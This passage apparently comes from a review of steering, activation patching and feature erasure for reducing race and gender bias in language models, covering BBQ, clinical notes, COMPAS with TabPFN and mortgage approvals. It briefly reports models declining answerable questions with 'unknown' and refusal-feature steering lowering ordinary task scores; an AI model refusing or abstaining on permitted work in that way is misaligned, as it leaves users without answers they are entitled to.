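Two features reduced the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. One, for neutrality and impartiality, also lowered accuracy on BBQ somewhat. The other, for multiple perspectives, cut the age score by 17 per cent and left accuracy about the same. In either case, the model may have answered "unknown" more often. Such answers raise accuracy on ambiguous questions and lower it on the rest, so overall accuracy can stay level while the model declines many questions it should answer. Anthropic did not report the answer rate.

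### Gains and side effects in later steering studies

The same doubt applies to *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), in which Siddique, Khalid and colleagues steered Mistral 7B with directions learned from BBQ. Accuracy on BBQ rose by an average of 12.8 points, to 65 per cent. In their example, a question about which of two men was driving a car, steering changed the answer from "David Li" to "Can't answer".

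A model that always answered "unknown" would get only about 50 per cent, so abstention alone cannot explain the whole result. But Siddique and colleagues do not say how much of the gain came from ambiguous questions. On StereoSet, where "unknown" is not an option, the average gain was about 1 point, and the score for religion got worse. They also report a gain of 8.3 points on CLEAR-Bias, whose sample question offers only two groups as answers, so steering probably also changed some preferences.

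Other studies have found that interventions can change behaviour they don't target. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one kind of bias can worsen others on StereoSet. Outside social bias, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying refusal features made a model safer but lowered its scores on many ordinary tasks.

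Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, steering towards 500 concepts and measuring side effects on language quality, knowledge, safety and both BBQ scores. No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. They used the absolute values of the BBQ scores, so an overshoot like Llama's would not count as an improvement.

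Steering can still change a preference when the model has no way to abstain. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six models choose whether to continue a text in African American English or Standard American English. Before steering, all six favoured the standard version even when the text was in African American English. Adding a dialect direction at four layers moved every model towards matching the text's dialect. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative method, and the models largely kept their fluency in standard English.

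## Race in clinical and criminal-risk predictions

Race is harder to erase safely from a medical prediction than from a hiring decision, because it is sometimes medically relevant. For example, gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that begins in pregnancy) is more common among Black patients. But a doctor who asks whether one patient's notes contain signs of the condition wants an answer based on those notes.

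### Where a language model represents a patient's gender and race

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct to write clinical vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients. The model exaggerated real demographic patterns. Its sarcoidosis patients were 98 per cent women and 69 per cent Black, compared with about 64 per cent and 38 per cent in American data. Its hepatitis B patients were 74 per cent Asian, when the real share is about 21 per cent.

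To find where the model represents gender, they used *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They saved the activation for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male". While the model read a request for a vignette, they put this activation in place of the one for a single token at a single layer. They then computed

rewrite score = (p*(Male) − p(Male)) / (1 − p(Male))

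where p and p* are the probabilities that the model writes "Male" before and after the patch. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model is now certain to write "Male".

The score was highest at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name. Copying the activation at its normal strength did not flip the gender, but doubling it made every patient male and barely affected fluency. The activation for "prostate" in "prostate cancer" worked as well, even outside medicine. In 25 of 26 sentences with openings like "The nurse was fired because", it changed the model's pronoun from female to male.

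Race was spread across more layers, since patches at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 all had an effect. The results also varied by group. With hepatitis B, patching layer 4 alone made 98 per cent of the patients Hispanic, but no single-layer patch made more than 54 per cent of them white. Patching several neighbouring layers raised the white share only to 61 per cent.

These patches assign a group instead of erasing it. A model that used to describe nearly all sarcoidosis patients as women and now describes them all as men is no less biased. But patching can show how changing the group affects a model's decision while the text stays the same. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety and asked a model whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the gender test, they first removed gendered words from the summaries.

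Patching in "Female" instead of "Male" raised the share of patients judged at risk by 3.5 percentage points, and patching in "Black" instead of "White" raised it by 8.25 points. When the prompt stated the group, the gaps were 3.6 points for female versus male and 4.3 points for Black versus White. The race patch may therefore overstate the effect of stating race in the prompt, though its results varied widely between prompts.

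### A race feature that also responds to cocaine

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for information about race in the sparse autoencoder features of two Gemma-2 models. They trained a probe on these features to predict whether a hospital discharge summary described a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race.

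In both models, the feature that best predicted race responded to the words "African American" and also to mentions of cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds. By itself, it had an AUC of 0.63 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.72 in the 9-billion-parameter one.

They then strengthened the feature and asked the models whether 500 patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. Race never appeared as a reason in the models' written explanations.

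Ahsan and Wallace interpret this as the effect of making a patient "more Black". But the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, so strengthening it may have worked partly like adding a violent history to the notes. Stating the patient's race in the same notes would have helped separate the two effects, but Ahsan and Wallace did not do this for belligerence.

### Invented patients and real hospital notes

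Ahsan and Wallace tested erasure by setting the race feature to zero while the models wrote vignettes. They compared this with instructing the models to avoid stereotyped demographics. The table shows the share of patients the models described as Black.

| Condition | Model | No edit | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | Gemma-2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
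| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature lowered the share by an average of 34 points, about twice as much as the instruction did.

The results were much weaker with real hospital notes. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each note, one describing the patient as African-American and one as white, and asked whether the patient was at risk of the condition. They also used 100 cases from Q-Pain, a set of medical scenarios in which every patient should receive pain medication. They measured the racial gap in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

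gap = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] for the Black patient − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] for the white patient

The gaps were statistically significant but mostly small. The gap of 0.15 for cocaine abuse changes the probability of "Yes" by at most about 4 points. The largest gap, 0.51 for fibroids, changes it by at most about 13 points. On the pain cases, the smaller model favoured Black patients by 0.17 and the larger one favoured white patients by 0.20.

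This time the researchers removed every race-related feature they had found, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. In three of the five tests, the gap did not change. In the other two, it fell by 0.05 for fibroids and by 0.03 (from 0.18) for gestational hypertension. Removing the features at five layers instead of one was no more effective. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients.

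They report that removing the features changed the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits by at most 2.9 per cent. This figure makes the edit look even weaker than it was, because it measures how much the answer to a given note changed rather than how much the gap between the two versions of the note narrowed. The racial gap shrank by about 10 per cent for fibroids and 17 per cent for gestational hypertension.

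Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is fairly localised in simple tasks but mixed with clinical concepts in realistic ones, so removing it fully might also remove useful medical information. The results may also differ because the two tasks measure different things. Vignettes are scored by the race the model writes, so removing a feature that promotes the word "Black" directly affects the score. In the hospital-note task, the text already includes the patient's race, and the model judges a diagnosis.

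An experiment in *Tracing the Latent Threads* has the same limitation. Three models guessed patients' race from sentences in clinical notes that contained only indirect cues, such as a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing and amplifying the neurons associated with explicit racial labels eliminated the most common error in each model, and at the mildest strength it corrected 75 to 100 per cent of those cases. Doing the same to neurons associated with indirect cues left some of the errors.

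A model that can no longer answer "Asian" will correctly label many white patients it had previously labelled Asian, without getting any better at interpreting the notes. The experiment did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

Other kinds of erasure might still work on hospital notes, despite the weak results so far. Ahsan and Wallace removed a few features at one to five layers. Karvonen and Marks edited whole race and gender directions at every layer, but neither team tried that method on clinical notes.

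Steering has also done little for gender bias in clinical text. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing one gender word in the prompt changed the model's answer about gout for 9.7 per cent of summaries and its answer about hypertension for 53.5 per cent. Two existing steering methods corrected 2 and 11 per cent of the model's errors, and introduced nearly as many new ones.

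Their own method looks at how the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" develops from layer to layer, and uses this to decide whether to adjust the final scores. It reduced the average rate of changed answers from 25.1 to 21.5 per cent. But simply rewording the prompt, with no correction at all, gave a rate of 21.2 per cent. (Adding the correction to the reworded prompt lowered it to 16.1.)

### Counterfactual records for a model that reads tables

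Many clinical and criminal-risk tools use tables of features instead of text. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) tried to reduce racial bias in TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*.

TabPFN learns from millions of synthetic datasets that its developers generate from causal models. It receives real data only when it makes a prediction, as a set of worked examples. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, found only moderate and inconsistent improvements in fairness, although one might hope that this training would make the model less dependent on biased data.

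Anderson and colleagues used two datasets. The first, from a calculator called UTICalc, describes 1,686 young children with a fever. UTICalc estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection, which helps doctors decide whether to take a urine sample with a catheter. The second covers 6,172 defendants in Florida who had been scored by a commercial tool called COMPAS, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. COMPAS became a standard test case for fairness after the news organisation ProPublica reported that it discriminated against African-American defendants. In this study, TabPFN predicted reoffending from the defendants' age, sex, race and criminal history.

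To find a steering vector for race, the team needed pairs of records that differed in race. The simplest method changes only the race entry. But a defendant's race might also affect other entries, such as the number of prior offences if policing differs by race.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) treats a prediction as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Constructing this counterfactual means changing the group attribute and then, in the words of *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018), "propagating the change to all descendants", which are the features that the attribute influences.

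Simple flips and full counterfactual records can produce different directions. In the worked example with h1 and h2, changing only the name moves the activation by (2, 0). If the feature behind h2 changes as well, the shift might be (2, 0.5). A vector from simple flips therefore represents the direct effect of race, while one from full counterfactual records also includes the effect of proxies.

Anderson and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write the full counterfactual records. They told it to change only features that race could plausibly influence, and to avoid stereotypes. A separate algorithm estimated the causal links in each dataset, and the researchers discarded records that violated those links. This left 271 of 398 pairs for the infection data and 2,853 of 3,696 for COMPAS.

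The quality of these counterfactual records depends on the accuracy of the language model's predictions and on the filter, which assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes. The team does not report which features the language model changed. Few of the features in the infection data, which include age and temperature, plausibly depend on race, so a good counterfactual record there should often be similar to one in which only race is flipped.

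### Seven reductions and one increase

The team measured the effect of race as the average difference in predicted probability between the two records in a pair. They subtracted one record's activations from the other's at layer 10 of 12 (numbered from 0) and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a vector v. They then steered along v at that layer with a strength of 75.

The table shows the change in the effect of race and in accuracy, both in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in accuracy.

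| Source of vector | Tested on | Effect of race | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection data, race flipped | Infection data | −15.4 | −5.5* |
| Infection data, race flipped | COMPAS | −8.9 | −4.3* |
| COMPAS, race flipped | COMPAS | +16.5 | −2.5 |
| COMPAS, race flipped | Infection data | −12.5 | −1.0 |
| Infection data, counterfactual records | Infection data | −2.1 | 0 |
| Infection data, counterfactual records | COMPAS | −1.8 | −2.0* |
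| COMPAS, counterfactual records | COMPAS | −4.6 | −0.6 |
| COMPAS, counterfactual records | Infection data | −8.8 | 0 |

Vectors from the counterfactual records generally lowered accuracy less but also did less to reduce the effect of race. Anderson and colleagues suggest that simple flips produce unrealistic records, so the resulting vector partly represents how unrealistic they are. They acknowledge that the sets also differ in size and filtering, which complicates the comparison. They also seem to have tested each vector on the kind of pair that produced it, so the reductions may be smaller only because the effect was smaller to begin with.

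The only increase came from applying the COMPAS flip vector to the COMPAS data. The vector modestly reduced the effect up to a strength of about 40, but raised it by 16.5 points at 75. The team suspects this happened because some features that correlate with race stayed the same in the flipped records. Yet this vector worked well on the infection data, and the flip vector from the infection data worked on COMPAS. If the COMPAS vector represents race, it is odd that it failed only on the data it came from.

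The team takes the transfer between datasets as a sign that TabPFN uses a shared representation of race. However, steering this strongly might weaken the effect of every feature. The activations have 192 entries and come from just after a normalisation step. If that step gives the entries a variance of about 1, an activation has a length of about √192, or 14. The steering vector, at 75, would be more than five times as long. Once the next layer normalised the sum, everybody's activations would look more alike, whatever their features.

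Steering could leave people in roughly the same order of risk, which would explain why accuracy fell so little. Steering with a random vector of the same length, or measuring the effect of another feature, such as age, before and after steering, would test this explanation, but the paper reports neither.

The evidence for choosing layer 10 is also thin. The team switched off one layer at a time and measured how much the effect of race fell. Switching off layer 10 reduced it the most, but only by 1.6 per cent, followed by layer 9 at 1.3 per cent. A successful edit at layer 10 therefore does not show that the bias arises there.

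### A direct effect that bypasses a layer

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly through the direct effect of race and not through correlated features. Their formulas do not support this. With x for the original record and x' for the counterfactual one, they define

direct effect = P(x', with layer 10's activation from x) − P(x)

indirect effect = P(x, with layer 10's activation from x') − P(x)

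where P is the predicted probability. The first formula measures how much of the change bypasses layer 10, and the second measures how much passes through it. Neither separates race from a feature such as prior offences.

Only race differs between the two records in a flipped pair, so correlated features cannot contribute to the difference in predictions, and any indirect effect must be race itself acting through layer 10. In the full counterfactual records, the number of prior offences can also change, which could contribute to both the direct and indirect effects. Testing the team's conclusion would require changing race and the correlated features separately.

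The size of the direct effect is also puzzling. The paper describes the patched activation as the layer's whole output. But if the patch had covered all the information about the person at that layer, no information from the counterfactual record could have bypassed it, and the direct effect would have been zero. The patch therefore probably covered only part of that information, and what counts as "direct" depends on which part.

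### Error rates before steering only

The team reports an *equalised odds difference* before steering of 0.171 for the infection data and 0.315 for COMPAS. This metric is the larger of the gaps between racial groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

They give no such figures after steering, so it is unknown whether the model still wrongly predicted reoffending more often for one group of defendants than for the other. The smaller effect of race is not enough to tell, because prior offences and other proxies can maintain a gap between the groups, and accuracy may have fallen more for one group than for the other.

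In 2022, UTICalc's developers removed race as an input and added the child's history of urinary infections and the duration of the fever. A separate study, *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), found that these changes reduced the racial gap in the true positive rate from 0.44 to 0.14, although both estimates are very uncertain.

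The study also modelled which children would get a catheter under each version. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation and 7 lost theirs. Of 180 other children, 8 gained a recommendation and 35 lost theirs. The overall rate stayed about the same. Expected outcomes, calculated from the cost of care, did not change significantly, and neither did the difference in outcomes between the groups.

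The infection data in the steering experiment included race and both features that replaced it in the calculator. The data were in a table, so the race column could simply be deleted, which is not possible with a hospital note. The experiment did not compare steering with this simpler option.

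## Mortgage decisions that are fair while a race direction stays active

Most of the experiments so far began with a biased decision and tested whether an edit would correct it. But in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B, one of the models whose hiring decisions Karvonen and Marks had edited, on mortgage applications and found that it approved applicants with Black-associated and White-associated names at almost the same rate. Its activations still differed between the two groups, and adding a large multiple of this difference turned nearly all of a small set of approvals into denials.

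Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model suppresses a racial bias that it still holds internally. The equal approval rates are well supported, but the evidence for a hidden bias is weaker.

### Nearly equal approvals

They wrote 1,500 pairs of invented applications. Each application gave a name, a credit score range, an income, a loan amount, the ratio of the loan to the property's value, and a county. The two applications in each pair differed only in the name. The software restricted the model to two answers, "A" for approve and "B" for deny.

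Gemma approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black-associated names. Its decision changed with the name in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated name. Because so few decisions changed, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap is about 0.6 percentage points. The model's confidence, measured as the difference between its scores for "A" and "B", showed no significant racial gap either.

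The model took the applications into account, since higher credit scores led to more approvals. But the random profiles may have included few borderline cases in which a name could change the decision. Incomes ranged from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million, so some applicants probably asked for many times their income.

The prompt was also short, and in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests the same model showed a large racial gap only when the prompt included details about the employer. The mortgage result therefore shows that Gemma was fair under one prompt, but it might be less fair under a more detailed one.

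### A difference that grows with the activations

At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann took the activation at the last token before the answer and computed the average difference within pairs:

μ = average of (h_Black − h_White)

The length of μ rose from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers interpret the rise as the model amplifying a racial signal, and the fall as a final safeguard that keeps the signal out of the answer.

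Both changes may have simpler causes. Activations in Gemma models generally get longer with depth. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that their average length grew from about 940 to 42,900 in another Gemma model, which has 46 layers. In the mortgage experiment, μ was about 1 per cent as long as a typical activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers the racial difference grew only about as fast as the activations themselves.

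The sudden drop may come from the software, a Hugging Face library that Tripathy and Buckmann used to run the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, for Qwen2 and Llama models, this library returns the last layer's activations after a final rescaling step and all the others before rescaling. If its code for Gemma-3 does the same, much of the drop from 1,200 to 8 is a change of scale.

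The names did leave a consistent trace in the activations, much as professions' gender associations stayed encoded in Llama after fine-tuning. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders at four layers to find the features whose activity differed most with the applicant's race, after adjusting for credit score and the other details. But none of the top features had a recognisable racial meaning.

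They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features are too small to isolate it. Ahsan and Wallace did find a race feature in Gemma-2, but it responded to the words "African American" in hospital notes, whereas the mortgage applications indicated race only through names.

### Forty times the effect of a name

For the steering test, Tripathy and Buckmann added μ, multiplied by a strength α, at one layer at a time. With α = 1, this moves a White applicant's activation by the average effect of changing to a Black-associated name. They tested strengths from 5 to 40 on 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 of the White applicants and 31 of the Black applicants. At layers 18 to 24, a strength of 40 changed nearly all of the 32 White applicants' approvals to denials. The same strength had little effect in early or late layers.

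Thirty-two cases are enough to show that the effect is large, but they all come from one prompt and one answer format. The size of the added vector is a more serious problem. If μ is 1 per cent as long as the activation, a strength of α = 40 adds a vector 40 per cent as long as the activation. An applicant's name changes the activation far less than this. The matched pairs correspond roughly to α = 1, and they show almost no effect.

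Strong steering can also magnify an effect too small to matter. Suppose the model's confidence in approving an applicant depended linearly on the activation, and a Black-associated name lowered that confidence by 0.05 on average. A drop that small would rarely change a decision. Steering at a strength of 40 would lower the confidence by 2, which would reverse every approval with a margin below 2. The flipped decisions are therefore compatible with a negligible bias in ordinary use.

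### Late differences injected earlier

Steering in late layers barely worked, even though μ was longest there. To test whether the late differences were noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took μ from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal in later layers while learning not to use it.

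The lower strength may still move the activation just as far, because the late vectors are longer. If the layer 46 vector is four times as long as the layer 24 vector, adding it at strength 10 moves the activation as far as adding the layer 24 vector at strength 40. A ratio of this size is plausible given how much activations grow in Gemma models.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that raw steering strengths can be misleading. The same strength moved activations by 12 to 27 per cent of their length across Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models seemed easier to steer by a common measure, but this trend disappeared when Wu and colleagues set the push to a fixed fraction of the activation's length.

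The late vector still had a strong effect in the middle of the network. This would be surprising unless any vector of that length had a similar effect, which a control experiment could test.

### Placebo names and the missing control

Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test. They built pairs in which both names came from the same racial group, computed the average difference as before, and steered with it. These vectors flipped far fewer approvals than the race vectors did.

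However, the placebo vectors were also much shorter, even relative to the activations, so at equal strength they changed the activations less. They were shorter partly because, if the names within a group fall on either side of the subtraction at random, most of their differences cancel in the average. Their shortness is good evidence that the activations differ systematically between the racial groups, but poor evidence that this difference has a special effect on decisions.

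A fairer control would use random vectors scaled to the same length as μ. Tripathy and Buckmann report no such control in the main text or the appendix.

Other steering experiments suggest that random vectors would do less. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four models. Directions learned from examples of a behaviour changed it substantially more than random directions of the same length. But Raj chose steering strengths that kept the drop in the models' scores on knowledge and reasoning tests small, while Tripathy and Buckmann set no such limit.

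A direction can also change more decisions than a random one for reasons unrelated to the concept it is meant to represent. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) describes models playing simple economic games by answering with a letter. Large pushes along two learned directions reversed 78 to 99 per cent of decisions, compared with 10 to 30 per cent for a random direction of the same length. But every large shift favoured a particular letter, regardless of which action that letter stood for.

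Tripathy and Buckmann always used "A" for approval and "B" for denial, so their vector could also be steering the model towards a letter rather than a decision. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found this fault even at moderate strengths. They learned steering vectors from judgements about social norms, and when they changed which letter stood for which judgement, the vectors mostly still steered the model towards the old letter. Those vectors came from comparing answers, whereas μ comes from comparing names, so the risk is probably lower for the mortgages. Repeating the mortgage test with "A" for denial would show whether the fault is present there.

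### An asymmetry that reverses between models

Tripathy and Buckmann's strongest claim is that the hidden bias is mostly one-way. Steering approved White applicants towards the Black average caused denials, but steering denied Black applicants towards the White average produced few approvals.

These two tests start from different decisions and push in different directions. A denied applicant with a very low credit score may be too far from approval for any plausible push to help, while an approved applicant may be close to denial. The fair comparison is with approved *Black* applicants steered towards the White average. If the model then denied many of them too, it would mean that large pushes cause denials regardless of direction.

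The paper describes this test inconsistently. Its list of experiments includes these approved applicants, but its results describe the corresponding group as people the model had initially denied. The table shows what the paper reports.

| Name on application | Initial decision | Steered towards | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated | Approve | Black average | Nearly all denied |
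| Black-associated | Approve | White average | Few flips, but the description is inconsistent |
| White-associated | Deny | Black average | Few approvals |
| Black-associated | Deny | White average | Few approvals |

A vector that simply made the model more likely to answer "B" would also produce the first and third rows, because it would turn approvals into denials and leave denials unchanged.

Like Gemma, Qwen2.5-14B treated the two groups alike, and the difference between the groups' activations grew through most of its layers. But steering was most effective on applications with Black-associated names, the opposite of Gemma, and it worked in later layers instead of the middle ones. If the asymmetry reflects stereotypes learned from human writing, it is unclear why two models trained on broadly similar text would differ this way.

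Llama-3.1-8B also made fair decisions, but steering did not reliably flip them. At the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half. The model would usually have written something else if it had not been restricted to those two answers, so its forced answers at those layers reveal little about how it evaluates applicants.

### Mortgage tests in which race did matter

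In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) asked five open language models to set mortgage interest rates for 197 simulated applicants. Each profile gave the applicant's race along with income, credit score and other financial details. All five models set higher rates for Black applicants on average, by 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

Cook and Kazinnik found a race direction from pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white". They then steered one group's applications along it at each layer, choosing the strength that brought the two groups' rates closest together. The table shows the average absolute difference within a pair and the number of pairs with different rates.

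| Model | Difference before (basis points) | After | Unequal pairs before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 64 | 53 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 75 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 24 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 | 52 | 19 |

Across all of Cook and Kazinnik's tests, steering reduced the differences by about a third on average and by about 70 per cent at best, but never removed them all. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers appear to have chosen the steering strengths on the same applicants they used to measure the improvement. The method also requires knowing each applicant's race, since it steers only one group.

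The sign of the correction depended on the task. In a simpler test that gave only race and a credit score, Mistral gave Black applicants with low scores higher interest rates but was also more confident about approving them. Steering its decisions on white applicants to match required a negative strength for interest rates and a positive one for approvals. Knowing that a model represents race is therefore not enough to predict which group a particular decision will favour.

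Another audit, described in Public Citizen's *study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, used real loan data with altered race and credit scores. Models from three leading firms recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates. Cook and Kazinnik worry that such instructions only mask a bias, and Tripathy and Buckmann have a similar concern about training.

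### What there is to erase

Ferraz and colleagues separate three questions that are useful for describing Gemma's race direction: whether information is present in the activations, whether the model uses it in ordinary decisions, and whether pushing the activations along its direction can change a decision. In their games, the base version of a Qwen2.5 model clearly encoded which action paid better, but the strength of that signal did not help predict the model's choices once they accounted for the actual payoffs. Yet when they removed the part of the direction that favoured a letter, small pushes along the rest shifted the model's preference in all nine games where one action was always best.

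Gemma's race direction seems to be in a similar position. It is detectable, and a large enough push along it changes decisions, but the approvals show almost no sign that the model uses it. The gap is only 0.13 points, so erasing the direction could hardly narrow it. Erasure might even widen it if the fair result depends on opposing effects that cancel, as may have happened when averaging the race subspace widened Llama's gaps in simulated hiring.

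None of this is known, because Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model but did not erase anything. They also found that changing the instructions or lightly fine-tuning the model could bring out a racial gap, although training aimed at a gap could probably create one for any attribute the model can detect. One could test whether the direction they found produces the bias by setting μ's direction to a neutral midpoint under those conditions and checking whether the gap closes.

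## What a successful or failed erasure shows about how a bias works

Pushing Gemma strongly along its race direction reversed mortgage decisions, but that did not show that the direction influences ordinary decisions. Erasure looks like a better test because it removes information instead of adding an unnatural amount, but its results can also mislead. If a bias disappears when its direction is erased, the model did not necessarily depend on that direction, and if the bias remains, the model may still have used it. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on grammar, facts and truthfulness, where researchers have tested these inferences directly.

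### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned the reasoning into a method for finding which information BERT uses to predict words. They used iterative nullspace projection to erase six linguistic properties from its last layer, one at a time, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

They added two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, which shows how much damage any deletion of that size does. The second restores the erased property by attaching the correct label to each activation and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. Otherwise, the erasure also removed something else.

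| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Basic parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
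| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Without any edit, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly in a test where it could see the word it had to predict. Probes detected phrase boundaries accurately, but erasing the boundary information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasing the property.

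The result for basic parts of speech is convincing. Erasing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, random deletion lowered it by about 4, and giving the labels back raised it to 97 per cent. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. That erasure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, random deletion lowered accuracy nearly as much, and giving the labels back raised it only to 74 per cent. In a second test, where BERT had to predict a hidden word, erasure and random deletion resulted in exactly the same accuracy.

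Both controls would be useful for testing a bias edit. Random deletions would reveal general damage, as they did when Gemma rejected every applicant in simulated admissions. Restoring an applicant's race as an explicit label would show whether the old gap returns in the edited model.

Elazar and colleagues warn that a probe can rely on any feature correlated with the label, so erasure may remove that feature too. Deleting a race direction learned from names could therefore reduce a bias that was about social class.

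### Edits that work in the wrong place

A successful edit is also weak evidence about where a model stores or computes something. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completes correctly. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in" so that the model no longer gives the correct answer. It then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that bring the answer back contain information about the fact.

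They then replaced each fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single layer. The edits were generally no more successful where tracing had found the fact, though they should have been if they worked by overwriting it. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

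One reason is that the edits nearly always worked. Average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. However, the result also held for other measures of success and when the edits were meant to erase a fact instead of replacing it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers contribute.

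Comparisons with random locations can also mislead. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined a method that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful. The method uses probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and adds a difference in means to their outputs. Editing the chosen heads worked far better than editing random sets of 16, which seemed to confirm that the model encodes truthfulness in the chosen heads.

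Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The chosen heads did about as well as an edit trained on all 1,024, but so did many of the random sets. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective as the full edit, and none of these had high probe accuracy. The original comparison had favoured the chosen heads partly because the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with low probe accuracy also had a noisy vector.

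A trained edit can add new behaviour to a model, while deleting a fixed direction leaves much less freedom to do so. This finding is therefore a bigger problem for methods that search for an effective edit, like Nguyen and Tan's, than for the résumé edit. When such a search succeeds, it shows that an edit at that location can change the decision, but the bias may normally arise elsewhere.

### Deleting a direction the model does not use

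A deletion can even remove a behaviour completely when the model makes no use of the deleted direction. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network that illustrates how. It turns an input x into three hidden values and then computes its output from them:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2·h2 + h3 = x

The output ignores h1, and h2 is always zero, so h3 does all the work.

Now suppose that a researcher deletes the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve h3 at all. Projection gives

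h' = (x/2, −x/2, x), output = 2·(−x/2) + x = 0

The output is now zero for every input, as it would be if v had carried the signal. But deleting h1 or h2 alone changes nothing. Deleting the combination works because h1 varies with the input and the projection transfers part of this variation to h2, which affects the output.

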